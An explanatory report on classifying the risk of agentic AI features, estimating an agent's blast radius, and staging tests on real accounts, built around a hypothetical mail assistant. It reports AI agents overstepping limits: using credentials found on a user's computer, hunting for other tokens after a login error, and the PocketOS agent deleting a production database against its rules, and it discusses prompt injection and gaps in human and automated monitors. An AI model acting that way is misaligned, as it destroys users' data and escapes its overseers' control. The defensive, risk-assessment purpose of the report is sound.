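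An agent with broader access can damage more things and reveal more private information. An assistant limited to a newsletter folder could not have deleted the accountant's letters from the main inbox. According to IMDA, persistent memory adds to the risk because an agent may store sensitive data from one session and still have it in the next.

Untrusted text is unavoidable in a mailbox, since other people wrote most of it. In OpenAI's tests of known prompt injection attacks, Sol scored 1.000 on attacks sent through connectors, which link a model to services such as email. It scored 0.910 on stronger attacks through search and other tools, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.697. If these scores are the share of attacks that the model resisted, about 9% of the stronger attacks succeeded against Sol.

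Summarising is a low-risk action on its own, but it becomes part of a high-risk feature once the agent can also send messages, because a successful attack does more harm when the agent can act. A developer who classifies each function separately will miss this higher risk.

Human approval can lower a feature's class, but only if the agent cannot skip it. OpenAI uses a system message, which the model reads before the user's request, to tell Sol when to ask for confirmation. When tested operating a computer, Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions and 0.99 on high-stakes messages. If those are shares of cases handled correctly, Sol got 1 or 2 in every 100 wrong. IMDA advises organisations to enforce approvals in the surrounding system where they can, because a model may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. For example, the mail assistant's software could reject any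 send call that lacked a recorded approval.

Requiring approval for every action would not work either. Suppose a volunteer gives an agent 20 tasks a day, each involving a dozen tool calls, and two of the tasks involve sending a message. Approving only the messages would take two decisions a day. Approving every tool call would take 240, and the volunteer would probably soon stop reading the requests. IMDA warns of both alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much after it has worked well. One practical purpose of classifying actions is to reserve people's attention for the few that most need it.

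### What each tier triggers

Singapore's government launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA published version 1.5 in May after more than 60 companies commented. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026), but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

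The framework has no official risk tiers. Under it, organisations should weigh the risk factors, limit the agent's access and autonomy, and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. The framework is more specific about when a person should approve an action. These cases include high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and irreversible actions. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions are permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. Users may also require approval for other actions, such as purchases above a chosen amount. Under this advice, the mail assistant would need approval to send any message but not necessarily to move a newsletter to the trash.

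IMDA also describes companies' own schemes. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, replaced its system for IT requests with an agent. It first scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, then used the scores to sort the requests into three tiers.

| Tier at Dayos | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
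|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections, changes to the list of accounts | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to security settings, permissions or live software | Nothing |

The scheme gives each tier a clear consequence, but some of its placements are debatable. Dayos regards everything in tier 1 as fully reversible. The company can cancel a mistaken password reset, but if the agent gave an impostor access for an hour, the company could not undo what the impostor read. Granting an access request may also amount to changing permissions, which belongs in tier 3. The case study describes one company's tiers and includes no error rates, so it doesn't show how well they work.

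The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels, based mainly on how independently they can act and what they can access. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's technical architects and are tested where appropriate. MSD does not consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels. It is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and plans to have it in place before allowing that much autonomy.

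Amazon Web Services (AWS) ranks changes to an agent by risk in *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, which is useful during a test because developers adjust their agents constantly. Low-risk changes need only pass automated checks, while high-risk ones go to subject experts and the business owner. Mature organisations apply the stricter review to changes that increase an agent's autonomy. AWS warns that sending every change to the same heavyweight board delays trivial edits, while approving everything as a formality lets through unexamined increases in autonomy.

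The size of a code change is a poor guide to which review it needs. Rewriting hundreds of lines that format the mail assistant's summaries could leave the risk unchanged, while deleting the one line that requires approval before sending would move the whole feature into a higher tier.

### Legal class under the EU AI Act

*AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview of the EU AI Act, describes four levels of risk: banned practices, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. High-risk status matters most for developers because it brings the Act's core duties, such as keeping technical documentation and making human oversight possible.

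Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be part of a product such as a lift, toy or vehicle, where EU law requires an outside body to check the product. Or it can have a use on the closed list in Annex III, which has eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Neither depends on whether the system is an agent or can delete files or send messages.

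Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the outside actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. They classify an agent that screens and ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not an accounting agent that triggers payments, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. They do not list coding agents as high-risk either, although a coding agent can erase a home directory.

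A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines through the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how the Commission would apply this test. The provider must determine the class before it places the system on the market or puts it into service, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. An unfinished CV-ranking agent therefore has the same intended purpose as the finished one. The rules for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

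The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act. The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. The Commission accepted comments until 23 July, according to its summary for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

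### Why a CV sorter is high-risk

A CV sorter can be high-risk even if it looks harmless when classified by its actions. It reads a folder of applications and produces an ordered list, without deleting anything or contacting anyone, and a recruiter makes the decision. But the order may determine whose application the recruiter reads, and recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III. According to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway et al., 2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, software that scores candidates' suitability is high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. Tools that write job descriptions may also qualify, but decisions about office space and lunch breaks fall below the Commission's threshold of significance.

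Human approval therefore has a different effect in law than in Dayos's tiers. At Dayos, an engineer's signature allows an action that the agent could not take alone. In the draft guidelines, the European Commission rejects the idea that a provider can lower a system's class simply by adding a human reviewer. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so providing it doesn't remove that status.

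Some systems with an Annex III use can escape the high-risk class through a filter in Article 6(3). A provider can rely on it if the system only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
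- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

The provider decides whether the filter applies, but the Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. One of the draft's examples is software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. By the same reasoning, a program that files CVs by job title might qualify. A program that marks CVs as "useful" or "less useful" would not, because it evaluates the applicants. The filter is also unavailable to any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. A program that ranks candidates would probably have to do this.

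### Agents that act together

The Commission's draft treats connected agents as one system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A developer therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents. For example, one agent could extract candidates' qualifications, another could compare them with the job description, and a third could send the invitations. Each task might look procedural on its own, but the draft classifies the combination, even if some parts would have passed the filter separately.

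The draft is less clear about minor components. One passage keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are separable and don't feed into the decision about an individual. A later passage denies the exemption to systems that form part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without making an exception for such functions. An agent that only detects duplicate CVs could be exempt under the first passage and high-risk under a literal reading of the second. The final guidelines may resolve this, but until then a developer that relies on the exemption should be able to show that the component is separate.

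### The mail assistant's legal class

If the developer consistently describes the mail assistant as a tool for tidying personal mail, it probably falls outside Annex III of the AI Act, because none of the eight areas listed there covers newsletters or private correspondence. The assistant could still delete two years of letters and write to the accountant without being high-risk under the Act. Other laws, including data protection law, would still apply.

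Broader marketing could change the classification. The Commission's draft would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising encouraged it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks providers may find it hard to overcome.

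Suppose the developer advertises its preview as "an assistant for everything in your inbox" and shows a shop owner asking it to choose the best five applicants for a job. Under the draft, the assistant would probably now be high-risk, even though its tools, the 1,000 volunteers and the danger to the accountant's letters have not changed. A developer that wants to avoid that classification has to review its demonstrations and sales material as carefully as its code.

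### Does "experimental" lower the class?

The best argument for giving an experimental feature a lower class is that fewer people use it. Suppose ten million people each give the finished mail assistant 280 tasks in two weeks, and its well-measured error rate is one wrongful deletion per 100,000 tasks. It would make about 28,000 wrongful deletions. The test would produce about 280 at the 0.1% upper bound from the 3,000 clean runs. Limiting the number of users limits the total harm, which is a good reason to test on a small group first.

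For each volunteer, however, the test may be much riskier than the finished product. At the upper bound, a volunteer with 280 tasks has about a 24% chance of at least one wrongful deletion, compared with about 0.3% for a user of the finished version. The volunteer's true risk may be far lower, but the developer does not yet know and is running the test partly to find out. Losing letters harms a volunteer as much as it harms a paying customer.

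Developers often watch experimental features more closely and can often switch them off faster, which is a good reason to give credit for monitoring and a working off switch. The label itself deserves no credit, because a company can call a feature experimental without adding either.

Some published guidance recommends tighter limits for immature agents. Dayos keeps its agent away from tier 3 requests because it considers today's agents too immature for them, and will reconsider once better safeguards have been shown to work in real use. IMDA lists immaturity among its concerns about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and advises organisations not to use it unmodified in critical systems, including those that handle sensitive data or payments. On this reasoning, the preview of the mail assistant should have fewer powers than the finished product. It could start by drafting messages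 for volunteers to send themselves, and gain the send tool only after the developer has evidence of how well it chooses what to write and to whom.

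## What does a blast-radius assessment examine?

A blast-radius assessment estimates the most damage an agent could do with its access before anyone stops it. Unlike an action tier, it covers the whole agent, including stored keys and shared folders it was never meant to have. It helps the developer decide what access to remove before a live test.

### From ships to software agents

The idea comes from engineering, and AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* traces it to ship bulkheads, which divide a hull into watertight compartments so that a breach floods only one. In AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures*, the compartments are independent copies of a service, called cells. If ten cells share 100 requests and a bad software update breaks one, 90 requests still go through.

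Kang (2025), who works at AWS, defines "blast radius" as the maximum impact of a system failure. AWS has used the phrase since at least 2018, when it gave a conference talk on how it minimises the blast radius of failures. AWS also calls it the "scope of impact", as in the title *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023).

Unlike a cloud service, which usually does harm by breaking down, an agent can do harm while everything works, because a mail server will accept a valid request to delete the wrong emails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore defines an agent's blast radius as whatever one mistake or compromise can reach before the agent needs a new authorization. This includes credentials, file permissions, network routes and any service that will act on the agent's behalf, and a warning in the prompt does not reduce it.

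Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. By May 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

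Controlled tests mostly measure how likely an agent is to fail. The developer could not learn from the mail assistant's 3,000 clean runs whether a failure would destroy one message or 40,000.

### What the agent can reach

The assessment starts with a list of every account, credential and connector the agent can use. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a standard written record for this, which reviewers can inspect before anyone connects the agent to production. The record covers what the agent can do without a human, which outside systems it can affect, and what sensitive data it can access or retain.

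For the mail assistant, the list includes the 1,000 mailboxes and, less obviously, the place where the developer stores the access tokens, the digital keys that let the assistant into those mailboxes. Volunteers won't see this store on a settings screen, but it may be the most dangerous item on the list because anyone or anything that can read it can open all 1,000 mailboxes.

A list of an agent's tools would not show all the authority it has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an agent also gets authority from its environment. For example, an agent that runs in an employee's account may be able to use whatever that employee is logged in to. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) describes how this access can spread. Company agents usually run with their creator's permissions, so if a worker with access to health records builds an agent and shares it, a colleague without that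 access may be able to get the records through the agent.

The next step is to list what the agent can write, delete, send or spend through each entry, with quantities. "Can permanently delete 40,000 messages in one task" is specific enough to base a limit on, unlike "can delete mail". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives two examples of excessive permissions: an email assistant that can write to any inbox, and a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's. Read access also needs its own entry because it allows disclosure.

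The assessor then has to trace what the agent can reach indirectly. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on trust and authorization in agents, describes one way to do this. The assessor draws a graph in which permissions link accounts to resources, and counts everything the agent can get to by following the links. Many services send password resets by email, so the mail assistant may be able to take over a shop account and spend money with its saved payment card, even though the assistant has no payment tool. Old messages contain passwords, and links to shared folders may let the assistant edit documents that a volunteer's colleagues depend on.

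Agents can extend their access through credentials they find. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used credentials it had found on a user's computer, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and searched for other tokens instead of asking. Anthropic also notes that an agent can cause damage innocently by misjudging its own blast radius, for example when it mistakes a shared resource for one used only for testing.

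### Backups, time and repair

For each kind of data, the assessor should check whether the credential that can delete it can also delete its backup. A mailbox's trash folder often fails this check, because an assistant with permission to delete permanently can empty the trash. A daily copy under a separate account would pass, but it would also create a second store of 40 million private messages, which increases the risk of a leak.

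The assessor also has to estimate how long it would take to notice a fault and stop the agent. The volunteers give the assistant 20,000 tasks a day, or about 830 an hour. If the developer needs six hours to notice a fault and another hour to switch the assistant off, about 5,800 more tasks will run. Some faults take far longer to notice. A volunteer might not miss the accountant's letters until the next tax return, after the test has ended and perhaps after the mail service has emptied the trash. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and recommends rate limits as one remedy.

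The developer has to rehearse a recovery to know what can be restored. They could fill a test mailbox with 40,000 messages, have the assistant delete them, and time how long it takes to restore them with their labels and folders intact. Until someone has done this, it is safer to assume that deleted messages can't be recovered.

The last step is to record the remaining risk and name the person who accepts it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to set out legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. This works well for risks to the company, but no manager at the developer has any obvious right to accept a risk on the accountant's behalf. The same guidance says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A test on real mailboxes full of bank statements and medical letters would probably not meet that standard.

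### The damage calculation

Suppose one task in 10,000 leads to a harmful deletion. Over the whole test:

280,000 tasks ÷ 10,000 = 28 failures

If the surrounding software limits deletions to 50 messages per task, 28 failures affect at most 28 × 50 = 1,400 messages. Without a cap, a single failure could empty a mailbox, and 28 failures in separate mailboxes of 40,000 messages each could affect 28 × 40,000 = 1.12 million messages.

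The cap makes the worst case 800 times smaller without making the assistant any more reliable. To get the same improvement from reliability alone, the developer would have to reduce the failure rate to one in 8 million tasks. By the rule of three, it would take 24 million test runs without a failure to show that the rate was that low.

The 28 failures are an average. Even if the rate is right and failures are independent, there is about a 2% chance of 40 or more, and 40 failures would put up to 2,000 messages at risk under the cap. The rate could also be wrong, since the 3,000 clean runs in the controlled test are compatible with a rate ten times higher, which would mean 280 failures and up to 14,000 messages at risk.

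A cap of 50 emails per task is inconvenient, since a volunteer with 600 old newsletters would need 12 tasks to delete them. It also works only for harms that grow with the number of messages. It would help little if the agent's first email sent a medical letter to the volunteer's employer, so sending needs a different kind of limit, such as a list of permitted recipients.

### When one fault reaches every tester

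The calculation above assumes that failures happen independently, but a faulty update gives every volunteer the same fault at the same time. Suppose an update on the fifth day changes how the assistant reads dates, so that in every task it mistakes the whole mailbox for old newsletters and starts deleting it.

| Case | Messages at risk without a cap | Messages at risk with 50 deletions per task |
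|---|---|---|
| 28 separate failures | 1.12 million | 1,400 |
| Faulty update, stopped after one task per volunteer | 40 million | 50,000 |
| Faulty update, stopped after a day | 40 million | 1 million |
| Faulty update sent to 100 volunteers, stopped after a day | 4 million | 100,000 |

A cap per task limits the damage much less when the same fault repeats 20 times a day in 1,000 mailboxes. The developer would also need a daily limit for each mailbox and a limit for the whole test that halts all deletions when reached. With a daily limit of 100 deletions per mailbox, the faulty update could delete 100,000 messages a day instead of 1 million.

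An average can hide this kind of risk. If there is a 1% chance that some update will empty all 1,000 mailboxes, the expected loss is ten mailboxes, fewer than the 28 in the uncapped example. The test would actually lose either no mailboxes this way or all of them, so the assessment should report the worst case beside the average.

Developers can limit the reach of a faulty update as cloud engineers do, by dividing the volunteers into cells and updating one cell at a time. Limiting that reach is one reason developers release features in stages. AWS specifies that cells should not share state, which can be difficult to achieve. If all ten groups of volunteers depend on one search service or token store, a fault there would still reach everyone. The faulty update may also come from another company. Anthropic points out that a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour at any time after a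 user has approved it, so the developer could face a bad update without releasing anything itself.

### How Anthropic limits three products

Anthropic distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and restricting what it can do. Its three main agent products use different restrictions because they work in different places and for different people.

In the claude.ai chat app, Claude runs code in an isolated container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only for the session, and the code cannot touch the user's computer. Anthropic considers the blast radius minimal, but the design also prevents Claude from doing much with the user's own files. A container like this would do little to protect the mail assistant's users, because the assistant reaches their mailboxes through a connector, and its delete requests take effect on the mail server however well the developer isolates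 the code.

Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the user's own computer. At first it could read files freely but needed approval to change them, run commands or use the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox in which the agent can write only inside the project's workspace and has no network access by default. The sandbox made many approvals unnecessary, so permission prompts fell by 84%.

Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a computer command is safe. Anthropic runs it in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and gives it access to a folder that the user selects. The user's passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. The folder can be read-only, open to changes, or open to changes but not deletions. A no-delete mode would have saved Matt Shumer's files if it had covered the whole home directory. However, an agent that can edit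 a document could presumably still erase its contents.

Anthropic loosened the isolation in Cowork's original design because a fault in the virtual machine would make the whole product unusable. It moved the part that runs the agent's decisions outside the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security. Isolation also means that a company's own security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine and has to rely on logs exported afterwards.

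Credentials and networks need limits too. Cowork's virtual machine receives a one-session token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a related arrangement in which an agent with broad read access prepares a proposal, and a separate identity with narrow write access carries out the approved operation. For the mail assistant, one credential could allow searching the whole mailbox, and another could allow only moving messages into a holding folder.

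None of these limits is perfect. Anthropic reports that outside researchers and its own testers have found ways past some of them, and that in two of the most instructive cases data left through a route the limits allowed. The flaws were in parts Anthropic had built itself, and the well-tested standard components held. A developer should therefore be careful about assuming that a new limit it built itself will be fully effective when it calculates the blast radius.

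Using several limits reduces dependence on any one of them. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting them, from a sandbox around the program to file restrictions, network restrictions, rate limits and a budget. They say the main difficulty is finding the tightest limits that still let the agent do its job. Tighter limits are not always safer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* summarises an account of internal use in which agents that could see too little made decisions from incomplete information. For example, a mail assistant that could see only the newsletter folder might unsubscribe a volunteer from a list without seeing, in another folder, that the volunteer had paid for it.

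### What human approval is worth

Many developers count human approval as a limit on damage. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the approval rate at 97%.

Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Two other findings are more worrying. Users rejected 39% of Claude's overall plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they examine some decisions much more closely than others. In an experiment arranged by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared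 early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own data. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was introducing auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. That model blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test of auto mode, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the second model missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

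For the mail assistant, we can compare these figures with the cap. Suppose each of the 28 failures would empty a mailbox, and a reviewer has a chance to catch each one.

| Protection | Failures that get through | Messages at risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1.12 million |
| Human approval, at 13.6% caught | About 24 | About 970,000 |
| Automated check, at 89% caught | About 3 | About 123,000 |
| Cap of 50 deletions, with no reviewer | 28 | 1,400 |

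The rates come from coding and may not apply to mail, where a volunteer can read the subject lines. But even a much better reviewer would leave more messages at risk than the cap would. Approval makes a failure less likely but does not limit the damage if one occurs, so a blast-radius assessment should first calculate the damage assuming the reviewer approves every prompt. Approval is still useful for actions that no cap can make harmless, such as sending.

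### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database. PocketOS and Railway have both published accounts of the incident.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which it did in nine seconds using a token it found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold production data, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could then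 recover was three months old, and rental companies had to deal with customers whose bookings they could no longer see.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token had access to the whole account. Crane says Railway did not offer narrower tokens, while Abdelwahab says they existed but admits that the process did not make the choice obvious.

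Tracing what the agent could reach through stored keys would have been the best chance of preventing the deletion. But the assessor would have had to check what each token could do. Listing this one as "for web domains" would have matched what PocketOS believed and left the danger undetected. Instructions did not prevent the deletion, even though, according to Crane, both Cursor's rules and the project's own barred the agent from taking destructive actions unless the user asked. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits Anthropic's description of an agent that misjudges its blast radius, although a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

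Checking the backups would have shown that one request could remove both the data and the copies PocketOS was relying on, though it would not have stopped the agent. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that PocketOS got its data back two days later. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports the recovery. PocketOS was lucky, because it had not known it could count on Railway's disaster backups.

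The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and stop it. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletions requested directly by software took effect immediately. Railway's main remedy after the incident was to apply the same delay to those requests.

Because the agent could reach that token, its task at PocketOS could affect live systems, even though the work was in staging and the people there had good reason to consider it a controlled test.

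### The lost television edit

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere because the finished edit had been deleted. In *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, Örn (2026) summarised the first report, in which sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that hundreds of days of work were gone. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI.

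TV4 investigated the deletion of a Swedish reality TV series' edit and concluded that human error caused it, that no AI was involved and that a backup had failed, as *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports. Before the investigation, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the role of AI as disputed, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* noted that there were no reports of what the agent was supposed to do on the server. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027.

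TV4's investigation is the best available evidence, though the broadcaster has not published enough for outsiders to check it. The case should not be listed as an accident caused by an agent. It is still relevant because a blast-radius assessment applies whether a person or an agent deletes the data. Rehearsing the restoration would probably have revealed the faulty backup in either case. If Aftonbladet's sources were right after all, listing what the agent could delete would also have led assessors to ask why it needed to be able to delete a finished season.

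### What the assessment can miss

An assessment can cover only the parts of an agent's reach that assessors find. A practitioner quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* worried that a company's agent might deal with a third party's agent, which might have unauthorized access to a fourth or fifth party's systems. The company would have no way to list all the systems its agent could reach through such connections. More capable models make the problem harder. Anthropic says they make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including ways around restrictions nobody thought to write down. It is therefore sensible to treat the estimated radius as a minimum and to repeat the assessment whenever the model, tools or permissions change.

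Some harms are also hard to count. The calculation above counts a newsletter and a letter from the accountant as one message each. A severity scale helps a little. Anthropic's runs from 0, for a fully reversible change in the user's workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, and rates deleting rows in a production database at 7. That scale suits damage to businesses, but it has no obvious place for harm to a volunteer whose sister learns of a diagnosis from a misdirected email, or for a client who stops trusting the accountant after a strange message. The assessor can describe such harms beside the numbers, but any figure assigned to them would be mostly invented.

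The hardest cases are chains of actions that Huang and Zhou call "individually safe but collectively dangerous". The mail assistant might summarise a medical letter, which changes nothing, and save the summary to a folder, which is easy to undo. If the volunteer already shares that folder with colleagues, the two steps together disclose the diagnosis without using the send tool.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) offers a partial answer in the form of a budget. Every resource gets a score between 0 and 1 for the damage it could contribute, and each action uses up some of the agent's allowance. The agent may use a resource only if:

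score of the resource ≤ total allowance − allowance already used

When an agent hands work to another agent, the amount of allowance already used carries over, so delegating doesn't provide a fresh allowance. Suppose the mail assistant has an allowance of 1.0, and the developer scores private letters at 0.4, outgoing mail at 0.7 and the shared folder at 0.4. After reading the medical letter, the assistant has 0.6 left. The software would block it from sending mail but would still let it save the summary to the shared folder. To prevent that, the developer would have needed to score the folder above 0.6, and would have done so only if they already knew that colleagues could read its contents.

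## How do developers review and stage a test on real accounts?

Careful developers run a live test in stages. Before each new stage, reviewers look at the evidence from the last one and decide whether the agent may reach more people or use more powerful tools. This review works best if the developer sets the pass mark before seeing the results and names someone who can stop the test without anyone else's approval. Published procedures agree on most of these points, but they don't specify how much review a small change needs.

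### What reviewers receive and who signs

For the mail assistant, reviewers would need to know exactly which version they are approving, including its model, instructions, tools and permissions. They would also need the class of each action, the blast-radius estimate, the results of controlled tests, the pass mark and stop rules for the next stage, and proof that someone has rehearsed recovery.

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about risk to evidence. It explains why a test is safe enough, which documents alone don't do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it treated full safety cases as an aspiration. The same format would suit a product test. The developer of the mail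 assistant might claim that no task can remove more than 50 messages, and show that the software rejects the 51st deletion. A reviewer could then ask whether the assistant can start a second task by itself.

The number of approvals usually depends on the risk. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* requires automated checks and a colleague's review for new tool integrations. For a new model, a new category of tool or more autonomy, it requires automated checks and approval by several people, including the technical lead and the business owner. The automated checks come first, so people don't review versions that fail them.

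OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a more formal process for models with dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process would not necessarily catch everyday errors, such as an assistant confusing letters with newsletters.

In both schemes, people with a commercial interest in the release have a large say. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes one possible check, in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A small developer may be unable to arrange that, but it can give a vote to a privacy or security reviewer who does not report to the head of product. It can also require several signatures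 to start a stage but only one to stop it.

### How published procedures divide the stages

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* sets out four states for an update: candidate, audit-passed, canary and committed. It was written for agents that modify themselves, but the same states also suit updates that people write.

1. The developer freezes the candidate so that nobody can adjust it to fit the test.
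2. The candidate passes the audit if, on fresh tasks, it clearly improves at least one chosen measure and does not make any protected ability worse by more than a set margin. It must also obey every fixed rule, such as a limit on permissions. A high score cannot compensate for breaking a rule.
3. In the canary, the candidate works with limits on users, tools, data, time or spending.
4. If it meets criteria that the developer set beforehand, it becomes the permanent version. Otherwise the developer restores the old one.

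The developer must keep the candidate unchanged during the canary too. If the developer rewrites the mail assistant's instructions on the fifth day, the evidence from the first four days comes from a different agent.

Nobody has yet shown that the scheme improves a real agent, and the evidence for it comes from a statistical simulation. The simulation does illustrate the danger of relying on an automated grader. When the grader greatly overrated the updates, a gate that relied on it accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. A gate that first measured the grader's error against a trusted reference accepted no harmful updates, but this protection failed completely when the sample used to measure the error was unrepresentative. The developer of the mail assistant should therefore have people check some of the grader's verdicts on the same kinds of mailboxes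 as those in the test.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) proposes a different sequence, which introduces in stages the software that approves or blocks an agent's actions, rather than the agent itself. The software first only logs actions (observe), then calculates what it would have decided (shadow). Next, it enforces its decisions for well-understood actions (selective enforcement), and finally for most actions (broad enforcement).

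The word "shadow" can cause a serious misunderstanding. A shadow run of the mail assistant blocks every deletion, but the shadow stage of *VeriWeave Govern* lets deletions through because the approval software is not yet enforcing anything. A reviewer who sees "shadow mode" on a form needs to ask whether real messages can be deleted.

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* gives the most specific numbers and recommends starting a new version on 5–10% of traffic. That is reasonable for an update to a small service. But if the finished mail assistant had ten million users, 5% would be 500,000 people, 500 times as many as in the preview. For a first release, a fixed number of people would be safer than a percentage.

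### Gates for the mail assistant

For example, a developer could require that, at every stage with real effects, the assistant can draft messages but not send them, and that deleting a message only moves it to a holding folder. Another developer could choose stricter limits.

| Stage | Exposure | Highest acceptable rate of wrongful deletions | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | 100 volunteers, 7 days, 14,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 7 |
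| Staff use | 50 employees, 10 days, 10,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 4 |
| Preview | 1,000 volunteers, 14 days, 280,000 tasks | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 19 |
| Canary release | 10,000 users, 14 days, 2.8 million tasks | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 19 |

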